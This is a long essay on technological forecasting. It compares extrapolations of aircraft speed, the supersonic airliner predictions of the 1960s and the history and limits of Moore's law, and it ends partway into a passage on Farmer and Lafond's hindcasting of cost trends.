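The US National Academies trace technological forecasting to the years after the Second World War, when the American government wanted to know which technologies would matter most to its armed forces. Ralph Lenz, who worked for the Air Force, tried to replace intuition with stated rules that other people could apply and check. He wrote up the first version in his MIT master's thesis, *A development of explicit methods in technological forecasting* (Lenz, 1959), and the Air Force published his report on the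 same subject in 1962. The best known of these rules is the precursor method.

### Combat aircraft as a preview of airliners

The precursor method uses one technology to forecast another. The forecaster finds a technology that regularly trails another, measures the lag, and predicts that the follower will match the leader's current performance after that lag. Combat aircraft and airliners looked like an ideal pair, because airliner designers borrowed heavily from military aircraft and reached each new speed some years later. If the lag is 14 years, a forecaster in 1960 can predict airliner speeds in 1974 from the speeds combat aircraft have already reached, without guessing what engineers will invent in the meantime.

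Hetman's *Methods of Technological Forecasting* (1977), a survey written for NATO, gives a curve for the speed of American combat aircraft: v = 17,400 / (1 + 140e^(−0.652x)), where v is the speed in mph and x is the number of decades since 1920. By this formula, combat aircraft reached 585 mph in 1944. The Boeing 707 entered service at about that speed in 1958, 14 years later. The formula puts combat aircraft at Mach 2.2 in 1959 and Mach 3 in 1964. If airliners stayed 14 years behind, they would reach Mach 2.2 in 1973 and Mach 3 in 1978.

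Hetman observes that the weak point is the lag between combat aircraft and airliners. The two rarely have exactly the same speed, so the forecaster has to interpolate, and the answer depends on which pair of aircraft he compares. The last long-range propeller airliners cruised at about 355 mph in the mid-1950s, a speed the formula gives for combat aircraft in 1936. This comparison gives a lag of nearly 20 years, which would put Mach 2.2 airliners in the late 1970s.

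Concorde began carrying passengers in 1976, between the two dates, so the method did well at predicting when the first supersonic airliner would enter service. But it completely failed to predict how fast airliners in general would fly. In 1980 the Office of Technology Assessment reported that the next generation of long-range airliners would cruise at no more than 600 mph, or Mach 0.85. The method would have kept failing even after military speeds levelled off, because it predicted that airliners would spend another 14 years catching up. The record of 2,193 mph set in 1976 implied Mach 3.3 airliners by 1990.

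A past lag is a good guide only if its cause is still at work. The jet engine had linked military and airliner speeds. Air forces developed it for interceptors, which needed it only for short flights, but it turned out to suit long-range airliners just as well. Supersonic flight didn't carry over as easily, because a fighter flies at its top speed for minutes, while an airliner would have to do so for hours, several times a day. In his 1962 lecture *Speed and Safety in Civil Aviation*, Bo Lundberg pointed out that designers of supersonic airliners would for the first time have practically no relevant military experience to draw on.

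The B-70 bomber was the closest thing to a military precursor. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What About a Mach 3 Transport* argued that a B-70 with a new fuselage could be ready three or four years before any other Mach 3 transport. But the article conceded that no existing design, including the B-70, met all the requirements for carrying 100 to 120 passengers across an ocean at a profit.

### The envelope curve

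Robert Ayres, a physicist who worked at Kahn's Hudson Institute in the 1960s, took the different approach of extrapolating the envelope curve over successive technologies instead of the curve for any one of them. His reason was that a forecaster who studied only propeller aircraft in 1939 could have foreseen their limit near 500 mph but would have missed the jets that passed it within six years.

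Hawxhurst (1974), in *Net Technical Assessment*, a study for the US Defense Department, explains the reasoning. The curve for one technology includes only refinements to that technology, so it gives a lower limit on future performance. The envelope also includes the usual rate at which inventors come up with replacements. It forecasts performance without identifying the invention that will deliver it, and Hawxhurst advises listing candidates separately. Forecasters must also avoid mistaking the limit of one technology for a limit on the whole field. For instance, the energy in chemical explosives no longer limited bombs once physicists had discovered nuclear fission.

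Airliner speeds in the 1950s are a good argument for the envelope. Lundberg calculated that airliner speeds were rising by more than 5 percent a year around 1925 but only about 4 percent around 1950. The 707 was then 65 percent faster than the propeller airliners it replaced, a gain that would have taken nearly 13 years at the 4 percent rate. A forecaster who had reasonably taken the earlier slowdown for the start of a plateau would have missed this jump.

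The method assumes that a successor will arrive in time and that people will adopt it. Hetman describes this as a kind of inertia, in which each new system takes over before the old one has used up its possibilities. For aircraft speed, only the first part of the assumption held. By the late 1960s, ramjets and rockets had already flown much faster than any turbojet, but almost nobody wanted to buy a faster piloted aircraft.

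Ayres's method overestimated particle accelerator energies for a similar reason. From 1930 physicists built a series of machines, each reaching higher energies than the last, and extrapolating the envelope gave about a million MeV (million electronvolts) by the early 1970s. Hawxhurst reports that accelerators had not reached that energy and attributes this to their extremely high cost. The curve could not have shown this problem because it plotted only energy against time.

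Forecasters also have some freedom in choosing which technologies to include under the envelope. Hetman includes a chart of speed since 1750 that runs from trains and cars through piston aircraft, jets and missiles to chemical and nuclear rockets, with labels for interplanetary and interstellar spacecraft. The date axis ends in 2000. Spacecraft keep the curve rising steeply after aircraft speeds level off, but they don't do the same job as airliners, so the chart can't be used to forecast how fast people will cross the Atlantic.

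In 1955 the Austrian rocket engineer Eugen Sänger published a forecast, reproduced by Lundberg in 1962, that extrapolated the speeds of the fastest crewed vehicles and of long-range airliners. The curve for crewed vehicles reached orbital speed in about 1971 and the speed of light before 2000, then continued slightly higher. The airliner curve reached Mach 2 in about 1969, passed Mach 5 by the end of the 1970s and reached orbital speed around 1980.

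The first prediction came true ten years early, when a person orbited the Earth in 1961. Lundberg remarked that this made the prediction look rather conservative, and that space enthusiasts might take it as support for the rest. It was very weak support, because getting from the Wright brothers to orbital speed had taken about nine doublings over nearly 60 years. Reaching the speed of light would take another fifteen, and Sänger's curve allowed less than 30 years for them. No crewed vehicle has gone much faster than the 25,000 mph or so needed to reach the Moon, about one 27,000th of the speed of light.

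### Checking the curves against the record

Forecasters also tried curves that level off. The formula for combat aircraft given above is a logistic curve with a ceiling of 17,400 mph, roughly orbital speed. Hetman's chart labels this a natural limit, because anything moving that fast just above the atmosphere stays up without wings.

The curve also fits past official airspeed records closely, although Hetman presents it as a curve for combat aircraft. It gives 612 mph for 1945 and 2,060 mph for 1965, when the records were 606 and 2,070. But for 1976 it gives about 3,750 mph, against a record of 2,193. Its inflection point is in 1996, so it keeps getting steeper for twenty years after the record stopped rising for good.

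*Forecasting maximum speed of aeroplanes* (Murthy and Staib, 1984) evaluated eight rival formulas. The table makes a simpler comparison, which shows how hard the problem was. It extends the official record in May 1965 by three basic rules and includes Hetman's logistic curve.

| Rule | Forecast for 1976 (mph) | Forecast for 2026 (mph) |
|---|---|---|
| No change from 1965 | 2,070 | 2,070 |
| 129 mph more each year, as in 1955–1965 | 3,500 | 9,900 |
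| 5.9% growth a year, as in 1939–1965 | 3,900 | 67,000 |
| Logistic curve with a ceiling at orbital speed | 3,750 | 15,300 |
| *Actual record* | *2,193* | *2,193* |

The rule that ignores the trend is easily the most accurate, but that is no reason to adopt it, because it would have been the least accurate ten years earlier. In 1955 the record was 822 mph. For 1965, the no-change rule gives 822, extending the yearly gain since 1939 gives about 1,040, and extending the growth rate since 1939 gives about 1,160. The actual record in 1965 was 2,070 mph. All three forecasts from 1955 were far too low, and the two forecasts from 1965 that extend a trend were far too high. Someone who switched to whichever rule had just worked best would have been wrong both times.

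The logistic curve did only a little better than steady growth over the first eleven years, even though it allowed for a ceiling. Its ceiling, orbital speed, was about eight times too high. Orbital speed does limit aircraft, but demand for faster ones ran out long before designers came near it.

### Supersonic airliners by 1970

The aircraft industry, which had designs, cost estimates and customers to consult as well as speed curves, also expected supersonic travel. In July 1959, Percival's *Jetliners of 1965* reported from a meeting of engineers in Los Angeles that 2,200 mph airliners were scheduled for 1965. Two years later, Aviation Week (1961) counted at least eight supersonic designs in the United States, Britain and France and expected airline service in the early 1970s. By June 1966, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Boeing Supersonic Plane*, Boeing was promising a 300-seat airliner for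 1974, nine years later than the date reported in 1959. Boeing said it would cost less to fly than any aircraft then in service.

In *Trends in Commercial Air Transport*, Boeing engineers Goodmanson and Romberg (1962) made the most detailed forecast. They expected supersonic aircraft to carry most long-haul traffic. Their chart of cruising speeds rises steadily through the propeller airliners, jumps with the 707 and jumps again to Mach 2 or Mach 3 in 1970. They estimated that the world's airlines would need about 450 supersonic aircraft by 1975, but manufacturers eventually built 14 Concordes for sale.

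Goodmanson and Romberg recognized several obstacles to supersonic air travel. They wrote that people under the flight path would probably not accept the sonic boom, which made supersonic flights across the United States extremely doubtful. Their forecast of 450 aircraft already excluded routes where the boom would be a problem, so the 1973 ban can't explain the error. They also noted that no American manufacturer could afford to develop such an aircraft without government help, and that many airline presidents, still paying for their first jets, were "hoping that the monster will go away".

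They also saw that higher speed would bring diminishing returns. A faster aircraft earns more only if the time saved is enough for an extra trip. Airports don't want departures in the middle of the night, so the number of useful trips a day rises in steps, and a small gain in speed may leave the aircraft on the ground for longer. They concluded that the time saved by flying faster than Mach 3 would hardly be worth having.

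The forecasters were wrong about cost. They wrote that every successful new airliner, with one exception, had been cheaper per seat-mile than the one before it. Jets had also given airlines a better return on investment than propeller aircraft, and the forecasters expected supersonic aircraft to continue that trend. They thought operating costs would keep falling as speeds rose to about Mach 2, even though they estimated that fuel would make up around half the direct cost of a supersonic flight. In effect they extrapolated trends in both speed and cost, and the cost trend reversed near the speed of sound. If they had applied their own rule about seat-mile costs to Concorde's actual costs, they would have predicted that the aircraft would fail.

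### A forecast that speeds would level off

Lundberg, who ran Sweden's aeronautical research institute, had no doubt that engineers could build supersonic airliners, and thought even faster ones possible. He declined to predict whether anyone would build them, because governments might pay for them for prestige. He asked instead how much speed passengers needed and what it would cost to provide.

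He started with the time that faster aircraft saved. Ignoring take-off and landing, a 3,000-mile flight took about eight and a half hours at a propeller airliner's 355 mph and just over five at the 707's speed, so a gain of 230 mph had saved more than three hours. Going on to Mach 2.2 would save another three hours but require a gain of 860 mph. Going from Mach 2.2 to Mach 3 would add more than 500 mph and save only about half an hour. Faster aircraft also would not shorten the trip to and from the airport, which took over an hour by taxi and could take nearly four by airline bus.

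Lundberg also rejected the idea that every hour in the air was wasted, because people eat, work and rest on board. He told of a passenger who had flown across Europe by jet and refused to get off until he had finished his dinner. He argued that for every distance there is a speed beyond which going faster makes no sense, and that the proposed supersonic airliners came close to it.

On cost, he estimated that a supersonic airliner would spend at most about two-thirds as many hours a year in the air as a subsonic one, partly because many of its flights would leave or arrive at inconvenient times. He expected heat and a complex design to make maintenance more expensive. He also expected subsonic aircraft to keep improving, which would widen the difference in cost. He thought the public was very unlikely to accept the sonic boom. He concluded that supersonic airliners could not compete even under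 the most optimistic estimates anyone had made.

He was right about nearly all of this, and he said it before Britain and France committed to Concorde. In the same lecture, however, he predicted tremendous markets for aircraft that could take off vertically or from very short runways close to city centres, and those markets never appeared. His advantage over his colleagues at Boeing was specific to supersonic flight, where he asked how much an extra mile per hour was worth to the person buying the ticket, which none of the speed curves included.

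The other forecasters were mostly right about what engineers could build. People reached orbit, and an airliner flew at Mach 2 within a few years of the date that the precursor method gives. Goodmanson and Romberg also foresaw the restrictions on overland flight a decade before they came. For the first fifty years of aviation, faster airliners had generally been cheaper to run, so a forecast of what was possible was also a forecast of what airlines would buy. Speed data up to 1965 didn't show that this was about to end, but estimates of fuel use, maintenance and time saved did, and Lundberg had most of those estimates in 1962.

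## Which parts of Moore's law stopped, and which went on?

Goodmanson and Romberg expected faster aircraft to be cheaper to run, but that stopped being true near the speed of sound. Gordon Moore's forecast about computer chips, made three years later, also linked performance to cost, and that link lasted nearly fifty years. When it ended, chips kept improving in some respects and stalled in others, so people who disagree about whether Moore's law is over are often talking about different quantities.

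### What Moore predicted

In 1965 Moore ran research at Fairchild Semiconductor, one of the first companies to make integrated circuits, which are chips that combine transistors and other components on one piece of silicon. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Moore (1965) considered how many components a manufacturer should put on each chip. Adding more lowers the cost per component at first, because they share the cost of the silicon and its package. But a bigger circuit is more likely to contain a defect that ruins it, so beyond a certain number the cost per component rises again. Moore found that the number with the lowest cost per component was then about 50 and had been doubling roughly every year. He expected the doubling to continue for at least ten years, which would bring the number to 65,000 by 1975. He also expected the cost per component to fall by 90 percent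 in five years.

Moore's original claim was about the number of components per chip that makes each component cheapest. According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, he drew his trend line through only five data points, the earliest of them a single transistor from 1959.

Ten years later Moore, by then at Intel, revised his forecast. *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* (Moore, 1975) split the roughly 65,000-fold growth in components per chip since 1959 into its causes. Chips had become 20 times larger in area, and finer lines had fitted 32 times as many components into the same space, which together account for a factor of 640. Moore credited the remaining factor of about 100 to "circuit and device cleverness", mainly designs that wasted less of the surface. The newest memory chips had almost no wasted space left, so he thought cleverness could add at most another factor of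 four. He therefore predicted that the doubling time would lengthen from one year to about two by 1980.

The slowdown came at once. Moore (1995), in *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law*, explains that he had predicted a later slowdown because he knew Intel had a new, denser type of memory chip almost ready. But stray particles from the packaging turned out to erase the chips' data, and Intel never sold them as memories. Moore's forecast would have been better if he had trusted his own arithmetic. A factor of 640 in 16 years is a doubling every 21 months, and the industry stayed very close to that pace for the next two decades. By taking an inside view and breaking the trend into its parts, Moore foresaw the change of slope while the line on his chart was still straight.

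Carver Mead, an engineer at Caltech, was the first to call the forecast a law, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Moore's Law*. Intel's *Press Kit* defines the law as a doubling of transistors every two years "with minimal rise in cost", a condition most people leave out.

### Transistors and density

Intel's first microprocessor, the 4004, had 2,300 transistors in 1971. Rubin, an AI processor that NVIDIA announced in January 2026, has 336 billion. That is 27 doublings in 55 years, or about one every two years, which matches Moore's law.

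Moore's method of splitting the growth also works for the 27 doublings from the 4004 to Rubin. The 4004 had an area of about 12 square millimetres, so it had roughly 190 transistors per square millimetre. Rubin consists of two chips in one package. Each is about 800 square millimetres, according to HWCooling's *Nvidia unveils its most powerful GPU yet*, so Rubin has about 210 million transistors per square millimetre. Higher density therefore accounts for 20 of the doublings, larger chips for six, and putting two chips together for the last.

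Chips can't get any larger, because the machines that print them can expose only about 800 square millimetres at once. Manufacturers can keep joining several chips together, but it isn't easy. HWCooling mentions reports that Nvidia cancelled a four-chip version because of technical problems.

Density is still rising, but more slowly. Nvidia's A100 of 2020 had 54 billion transistors on 826 square millimetres, or 66 million per square millimetre. Rubin is 3.2 times as dense, which is a doubling every 3.6 years, compared with every 2.7 years between 1971 and 2020. The newest manufacturing processes suggest a further slowdown. TechInsights' *Scaling Turns Into More-Than-Moore* describes how, for decades, each new generation of chips shrank dimensions by about 30 percent and so doubled density. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC began volume production of its N2 process at the end of 2025. Tom's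 Hardware's *TSMC begins quietly volume production of 2nm-class chips* reports that N2 is only 15 percent denser than the previous process, N3E, or up to 20 percent denser for pure logic. A16, due to follow, adds another 7 to 10 percent. At 15 percent per generation, density takes five generations to double.

Published figures for transistor density need careful reading. TechSpot cites estimates of 313 million transistors per square millimetre for N2 and 238 million for 18A, Intel's rival process, while TrendForce puts 18A at 184 million. Such figures describe the densest blocks a process can make, and whole chips are less dense. Engineers also name generations after lengths in nanometres (nm, millionths of a millimetre), such as 28 nm or 2 nm, but these names no longer refer to a real dimension. In the 2 nm generation, neighbouring gates, which switch the transistors on and off, are about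 45 nm apart.

### Dennard scaling and the end of rising clock speeds

In his 1965 article Moore also wrote that a smaller circuit can run faster for the same power per unit area. Robert Dennard and five colleagues at IBM turned this into exact rules in 1974, as The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) recounts. The rules describe what happens when engineers divide every dimension of a transistor, and its voltage, by the same factor k.

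1. Each transistor takes up k² times less area, so k² times as many fit on the chip.
2. The electric field inside it, which is voltage divided by distance, stays the same, so the transistor works as before.
3. Its capacitance C, the charge it needs per volt, depends on area divided by the thickness of the insulation, so C falls by a factor of k. The current I also falls by k.
4. The time it takes to switch is roughly CV/I, where V is the voltage. This falls by k, so the chip can run k times as fast.
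5. Each switch takes energy of about CV², which falls by k³. The transistor switches k times as often, so its power falls by k².
6. The chip now has k² times as many transistors, each using k² times less power, so it produces no more heat per unit area than before.

The table gives the results for one generation, in which k is about 1.4. The last column applies if engineers shrink the transistor but can't lower the voltage.

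| Quantity | Voltage falls with size | Voltage stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors per unit area | × 2 | × 2 |
| Speed | × 1.4 | × 1.4 |
| Energy per switch | × 0.35 | × 0.7 |
| Power per transistor | × 0.5 | × 1 |
| Heat per unit area | × 1 | × 2 |

Real chips followed these rules only loosely. *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS*, by Horowitz, Alon and colleagues, shows that processors ran on 5 volts until the mid-1990s. The voltage then fell in proportion to feature size, at about 10 volts per micrometre (1,000 nm), until the 130 nm generation, when it nearly stopped falling. The same rule would have given 0.28 volts at 28 nm, but those chips needed about three times as much.

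Leakage stopped the voltage from falling. A transistor conducts when the voltage on its gate exceeds a threshold, and should be off below it. But heat gives some electrons enough energy to get through anyway, and their number grows exponentially as the threshold falls. A worked example by Horowitz and colleagues implies that leakage grows about tenfold for every 80 millivolts the threshold drops. They calculate that a 90 nm circuit running on 1 volt works best with a threshold of 182 millivolts. Halving that threshold would multiply the leakage by about 14. Engineers can't shrink this effect along with the transistor, because it depends on temperature and not on size. They also can't keep the threshold fixed and lower only the supply voltage, because the circuit then slows down.

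Dennard, Cai and Kumar (2006) reported in *A Perspective on Today's Scaling Challenges and Possible Future Directions* that leakage already made up a significant part of total power in fast chips by the 90 nm generation, in the mid-2000s. They calculated that two more generations at a fixed voltage would quadruple the heat produced per unit area.

Designers had also used up their margin for extra heat. They had been doubling clock speed, the number of steps a processor takes per second, each generation, although faster transistors accounted for only a factor of 1.4. They got the rest by dividing the work into shorter steps. Horowitz and colleagues found that heat per unit area had grown 30-fold, even though the voltage was falling for much of that time.

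Clock speeds levelled off abruptly after 2004. They had risen from 0.74 megahertz in the 4004 to 3.8 gigahertz in Intel's fastest Pentium 4 of 2004, doubling every 2.7 years. Twenty years later, Intel's fastest desktop processor could briefly reach 6.2 gigahertz. At the earlier pace, it would have reached about 670 gigahertz.

The industry used its extra transistors to put several processors on each chip. Two processors at half speed can do as much as one at full speed with less energy, if the work can be split between them. Dennard and colleagues calculated that after two more generations, with slightly lower voltages, a chip could hold four times as many processors, each about 32 percent faster, for the same total power. Graphics and neural networks benefited greatly because they consist largely of independent multiplications, while programs that can't split their work gained little.

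### Energy and the price of AI computing

The energy needed per operation has kept falling, but by less per generation than it used to. A full generation of Dennard scaling cut it by about 65 percent. TSMC's N2 process cuts power by 25 to 30 percent at the same speed, which is about what the table gives for a fixed voltage.

Complete AI processors have improved faster than this because their designs have improved too. By Nvidia's specifications, the B200 of 2024 does about seven times as much 16-bit arithmetic per second as the A100 of 2020 while using two and a half times the power, so the energy per operation fell by about two-thirds in four years. Nvidia says Rubin can produce up to ten times as much output per unit of energy as Blackwell, the B200's generation, but that is a best case for one kind of work.

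Price-performance, the amount of computing a buyer gets per dollar, has also kept improving. In *Trends in GPU Price-Performance* (2022), Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI studied 470 graphics processors (GPUs), the type of chip that runs most AI. They found that operations per second per dollar doubled about every two and a half years between 2006 and 2021, and much of that period came after clock speeds stopped rising.

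It also continued for years after transistors had stopped getting much cheaper, so the later gains must have come partly from using transistors better. Nvidia's Rubin chip shows how large such gains can be. It has about 62 percent more transistors than its predecessor, according to Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Rubin GPU Packs 336 Billion Transistors*. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia debuts Rubin chip with 336B transistors* (2026) reports that it does five times as much low-precision arithmetic, 50 quadrillion operations a second against 10. Low-precision arithmetic per transistor therefore roughly tripled in one generation.

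Moore called this cleverness in 1975, and some of it will run out in the same way. For instance, AI processors have moved from 16-bit numbers to 8-bit and then 4-bit numbers, which need far less circuitry to multiply. Only two more halvings would bring them to a single bit, and they can't get smaller than that.

Memory has lagged behind processors. Asterisk's *How Hardware Affects AI Progress* reports that processor speed increased 90,000-fold over twenty years, while memory bandwidth, the rate at which memory delivers data, increased 30-fold. Rubin widens the gap because it does five times as much arithmetic as the previous generation with only 2.8 times the memory bandwidth.

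### Did transistors stop getting cheaper?

Flamm's *Measuring Moore's Law* (2020) estimates that the cost of making a transistor fell by 20 to 30 percent a year for decades. Each new generation of manufacturing technology made a finished silicon wafer more expensive, but doubled the number of transistors on it, which more than offset the increase.

In 2014 Zvi Or-Bach, the head of a company that develops stacked chips, argued that the cost per transistor had stopped falling with the 28 nm generation, which TSMC had put into mass production a couple of years earlier. Beyond 28 nm, manufacturers had to print the finest layers in several passes and build transistors as upright fins, which added many steps to each wafer. Milind Shah of Google supported Or-Bach's claim at an engineering conference in December 2023, where he presented a chart showing a flat cost per transistor since 28 nm.

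Sources disagree about what happened to the cost per transistor next. Tom's Hardware's *Chips aren't getting cheaper to make* reads Shah's figures as showing a slight increase since 2012. Asterisk cites estimates from the consultancy International Business Strategies in which costs rose after 2011 and, by the 3 nm generation, had returned to their level of about 2005. Creative Strategies' *Foundry Economics in the AI Age* finds costs flat, with marginal improvements, through N3E, and rising only at N2 and A16. In the 2010s, Intel disputed claims that costs had stopped falling. It told investors that its own cost per transistor was still falling at 14 and 10 nm because it was increasing density faster than usual. Its 10 nm process then arrived about three years late.

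Manufacturers keep their costs secret, so nobody outside them can settle this. Some estimators also have a stake in the answer, including Or-Bach, whose company offered an alternative to shrinking transistors. Outsiders mostly see prices, which include the manufacturer's profit. TSMC's gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, rose from about 48 percent in 2012 to nearly 60 percent in 2025. That would raise prices by about 30 percent even if costs had not changed.

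But the disagreement between the estimates is small compared with the slowdown. If costs had kept falling by 25 percent a year from 2012, a transistor in 2026 would cost less than 2 percent of its 2012 price. None of the independent estimates shows a fall close to that large. A simple calculation also supports a recent rise in the cost per transistor. N2 fits 15 percent more transistors into the same area, so each one gets cheaper only if the cost of a wafer rises by less than 15 percent.

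Moore's law in its 1965 form, which concerned the cheapest way to make a component, ended or nearly ended around 2012, but the version about the number of transistors continued. Makers of washing machines or car parts have had little reason since then to move beyond the 28 nm manufacturing process. Companies that make phones and AI processors have moved to smaller processes because they also want speed and lower power.

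### Why the shrinking continued

The basic design of the transistor kept working as engineers repeatedly shrank it. Moore described this in 1995 as an exception to Murphy's law, the saying that whatever can go wrong will. Smaller transistors were faster, cheaper and more reliable, and they used less power, so engineers rarely had to trade one benefit for another. When part of the design failed, they could replace it and keep the rest. They changed the insulation under the gate in 2007, raised the channel into a fin in 2011 and, with N2, wrapped the gate all the way around the channel.

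Demand grew enough to pay for the next generation. If prices fall by 25 percent a year, a manufacturer has to sell a third more transistors each year to keep its revenue level. Sales grew far faster than that because people kept finding new uses for cheaper transistors, from pocket calculators to phones. Moore called the market "fantastically elastic". He estimated that the cost of a transistor had fallen ten-million-fold by 1995. The only comparable case he could find was printing, if one starts from carving letters in stone.

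The industry also coordinated its work. A chipmaker can't use a finer process until other companies supply good enough lenses, light sources, chemicals and measuring instruments, and each of these is of little use without the others. From the 1990s the Semiconductor Industry Association published a roadmap of what each generation would require and when. The version Moore discussed in 1995 ran to 2010. The roadmap let a supplier invest in a tool years ahead, fairly confident that the matching parts would exist. The Computer History Museum's *2015* describes Moore's prediction as self-fulfilling. The roadmap probably did more to steady the pace than to make the shrinking possible, because no schedule could have helped if smaller transistors had worked worse.

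Most of all, companies kept increasing their research. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb, 2020) estimates the number of researchers by adding up research spending by Intel, Samsung and several dozen other chip and equipment makers, then dividing it by the wages of skilled workers. Keeping transistor density growing at about 35 percent a year took 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in 1971. Research effort therefore grew by about 7 percent a year, and output per researcher fell at nearly the same rate.

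That conclusion depends on measuring progress in percentages. By the number of transistors added to a chip each year, researchers became vastly more productive. But a straight line on a logarithmic chart represents steady percentage growth, and the Moore's law line stayed straight only because research effort doubled about every ten years. The chart doesn't show that effort, just as the charts of air speed didn't show military budgets.

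### Predictions that the law would end

People have forecast the end of Moore's law many times, and they usually named a specific obstacle.

- **Early 1980s: difficulty.** Moore told an interviewer that he had long been nervous about using his own law in business decisions. Past advances had been so hard that he doubted the industry could keep up the pace, as Vanston and Vanston, in *Planning Tools for Informed Decisions*, recall. It kept up for three more decades.
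- **1980s: optics at one micrometre.** Moore later admitted that he and others had expected ordinary optical printing to fail at this size. Manufacturers passed it by the end of the decade using shorter wavelengths of light.
- **1995: optics at 0.18 micrometres.** Moore saw no way for conventional optics to go further and thought that this time the materials themselves were the problem. He was careful not to call it an insurmountable barrier. Manufacturers reached 0.18 micrometres in 1999, and with better lenses, a film of water under the lens and repeated exposures they used ultraviolet lasers for another twenty years.
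- **1999: the gate insulator.** David Muller and colleagues at Bell Labs calculated that silicon dioxide stops insulating below 0.7 nm, a thickness the industry was on course to approach by about 2012. In 2006 Dennard and colleagues wrote that thinning had already come to an end unless a new material succeeded. Intel introduced one based on hafnium the next year.
- **2013: cost.** Robert Colwell, a former chief architect at Intel who was then at the US defence research agency DARPA, named 2020 as the earliest likely end, with 2022 as an alternative, at the 7 or 5 nm generation. He expected economics to stop the law before physics did. TSMC has since put 3 and 2 nm processes into production.

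Most of these forecasters were right about the obstacle. Silicon dioxide, for example, can't insulate at 0.7 nm. But they mistook the limit of one material or technique for a limit on shrinking itself, and engineers found replacements. Hawxhurst had warned forecasters about this mistake in 1974. Colwell, by contrast, was largely right that costs would stop falling but wrong to expect this to stop transistors from shrinking.

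Some predicted limits do hold, and the leakage limit was one of them. The forum comment *Did the industry predict these problems and their consequences?* points out that Dennard's 1974 paper mentioned the problem, and that he and two colleagues described it in detail in 1995, about ten years before clock speeds stopped rising. The industry knew about both the leakage limit and the insulator limit well in advance. It found a replacement for the insulator but no way around the leakage, and in 1995 nobody could have been sure which of the two limits it would overcome.

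### The limits that remain

Gates in the newest transistors are roughly 15 nm long, or about 60 silicon atoms. Shorter gates control the current less well. Electrons can also tunnel through a barrier without having the energy to climb over it, and the chance of this grows exponentially as the barrier gets thinner. Asterisk cites a 2015 estimate that silicon gates can't go below 4 or 5 nm, and in 2023 it predicted that the industry would reach this limit by about 2030. A different material could lower the limit. Researchers in China have reported a transistor with a gate of just 0.34 nm, but making one in a laboratory is much easier than making hundreds of billions on a chip.

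Printing is also approaching its limits. The most advanced machines use light with a wavelength of 13.5 nm, and Paolo Gargini, who chairs the industry's current roadmap, predicted in Asterisk that this method will reach its limit around 2029. That date is somewhat doubtful, given how earlier forecasts about optics turned out.

Manufacturers can also stack transistors. Memory makers already build flash chips with hundreds of layers, and stacking the two types of transistor used in processors could double their density. But stacking makes cooling harder. In 1965 Moore argued that chips wouldn't overheat because they are flat, so every component lies close to a surface that can lose heat. A stacked processor loses part of that advantage. Rubin is still mostly flat, yet its racks already need liquid cooling.

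Moore came to worry more about money than physics. When Intel started in 1968, a typical machine for its factory cost $12,000. By 1995 he expected such a machine to cost $12 million within a couple of years, and a complete factory to cost $3 billion. Chip sales were also growing faster than the world economy. If that had continued, he calculated, they would have made up 10 percent of world output by 2025 and all of it by the middle of the century. He concluded that revenue growth had to slow, and that finance would then determine how fast the technology advanced.

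Revenue growth did slow, and chip sales were about 0.6 percent of world output in 2024. Yet the number of transistors per chip kept doubling for decades after Moore's warning, partly because the cost of the machines also grew more slowly. The most expensive printing machine now costs nearly $400 million. That price doubled about five times in the last thirty years, compared with ten times in the thirty years before. Companies also shared the cost by leaving production to a few specialists. More than twenty firms made the most advanced chips at the start of the century, and only TSMC, Samsung and Intel do now. A leading factory costs $20 billion or more, so this consolidation can't go much further.

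### Why chips kept shrinking when aircraft stopped accelerating

Information has no fixed size, so a transistor a thousand times smaller can represent the same 1 or 0, and it takes less energy to switch. Engineers could therefore keep shrinking transistors for a very long time before meeting a physical limit. The lines on chips were 25 micrometres wide in 1961 and are now more than a thousand times narrower, so over a million times as many transistors fit in the same area. An airliner, by contrast, has to carry people, whose size is fixed, through air that resists more the faster it flies. The speed of sound is only 25 times the speed of the Wright brothers' first flight.

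Faster aircraft and better chips also benefited customers differently. Each increase in aircraft speed saves less time than the last, as Lundberg showed, and there is a limit to how many trips a passenger can take. Buyers of computing found new uses for it whenever the price fell. Until about 2012, better chips also cost less per transistor, so manufacturers never needed customers who would pay extra just for smaller transistors.

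Computers differ least from vehicles in clock speed, which rose for thirty years until heat limited it, much as heat limited the speed of aircraft. Chip designers then added more processors instead of making each one faster, as airlines had bought larger aircraft instead of faster ones. Someone who judged computers only by clock speed would group them with airliners.

The economic incentive to make new generations of chips has also weakened since transistors stopped getting cheaper. Each generation now has to do work valuable enough to justify its higher cost, as Creative Strategies argues, and supersonic airliners failed to justify theirs. AI companies are paying for the new chips now, and a trend that depends on a few rich customers can end, as airspeed records did when air forces lost interest. But demand for the newest chips is broader than demand for Mach 3 aircraft, which almost nobody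 except air forces ever bought. TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, expected both smartphones and AI to fill the N2 factories in 2026.

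## How accurate is plain extrapolation across many technologies?

Extending the trend worked for transistor counts and failed for aircraft speed. Two famous cases can't show which outcome is more common, so several research groups have collected data on dozens of ordinary technologies, from beer to memory chips. They test forecasting rules by *hindcasting*, which means picking a past date, forecasting from the data up to then, and comparing the forecast with what happened next.

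In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) tested a simple forecasting rule on the costs of 53 technologies. The rule takes the average yearly percentage change over the last five years and continues it from the latest known cost. They applied it from every possible starting year to every later year on record, up to 20 years ahead, which produced 6,391 forecasts. A five-year window doesn't give the best forecasts, but many of the records were short, and a small window left more years for testing. Technologies with long records supplied far more of the forecasts, but weighting every technology equally made little difference to the results.

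### Why errors accumulate

The usual way to extrapolate a technology's cost is to draw the best straight line through past data on a logarithmic scale. This treats each year's departure from the line as temporary, so after an unusually good year the forecaster expects the cost to return to the line. But a manufacturer that finds a cheaper process normally keeps using it, and the next improvement starts from the new, lower cost.

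Farmer and Lafond therefore replaced the line with a *random walk with drift*. Each year the logarithm of the cost changes by a constant amount, the drift, plus a random shock whose effect is permanent. Because these shocks accumulate, forecasts would be less accurate at longer horizons even if the forecaster knew the drift exactly. In practice the forecaster has to estimate the drift from past data, which adds a second error.

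To derive the size of the total error, let y be the natural logarithm of the cost, μ its drift and K the standard deviation of its yearly shocks. The forecaster uses m past yearly changes to forecast τ years ahead.

1. The true value in τ years will be today's y, plus μτ, plus the sum of τ future shocks.
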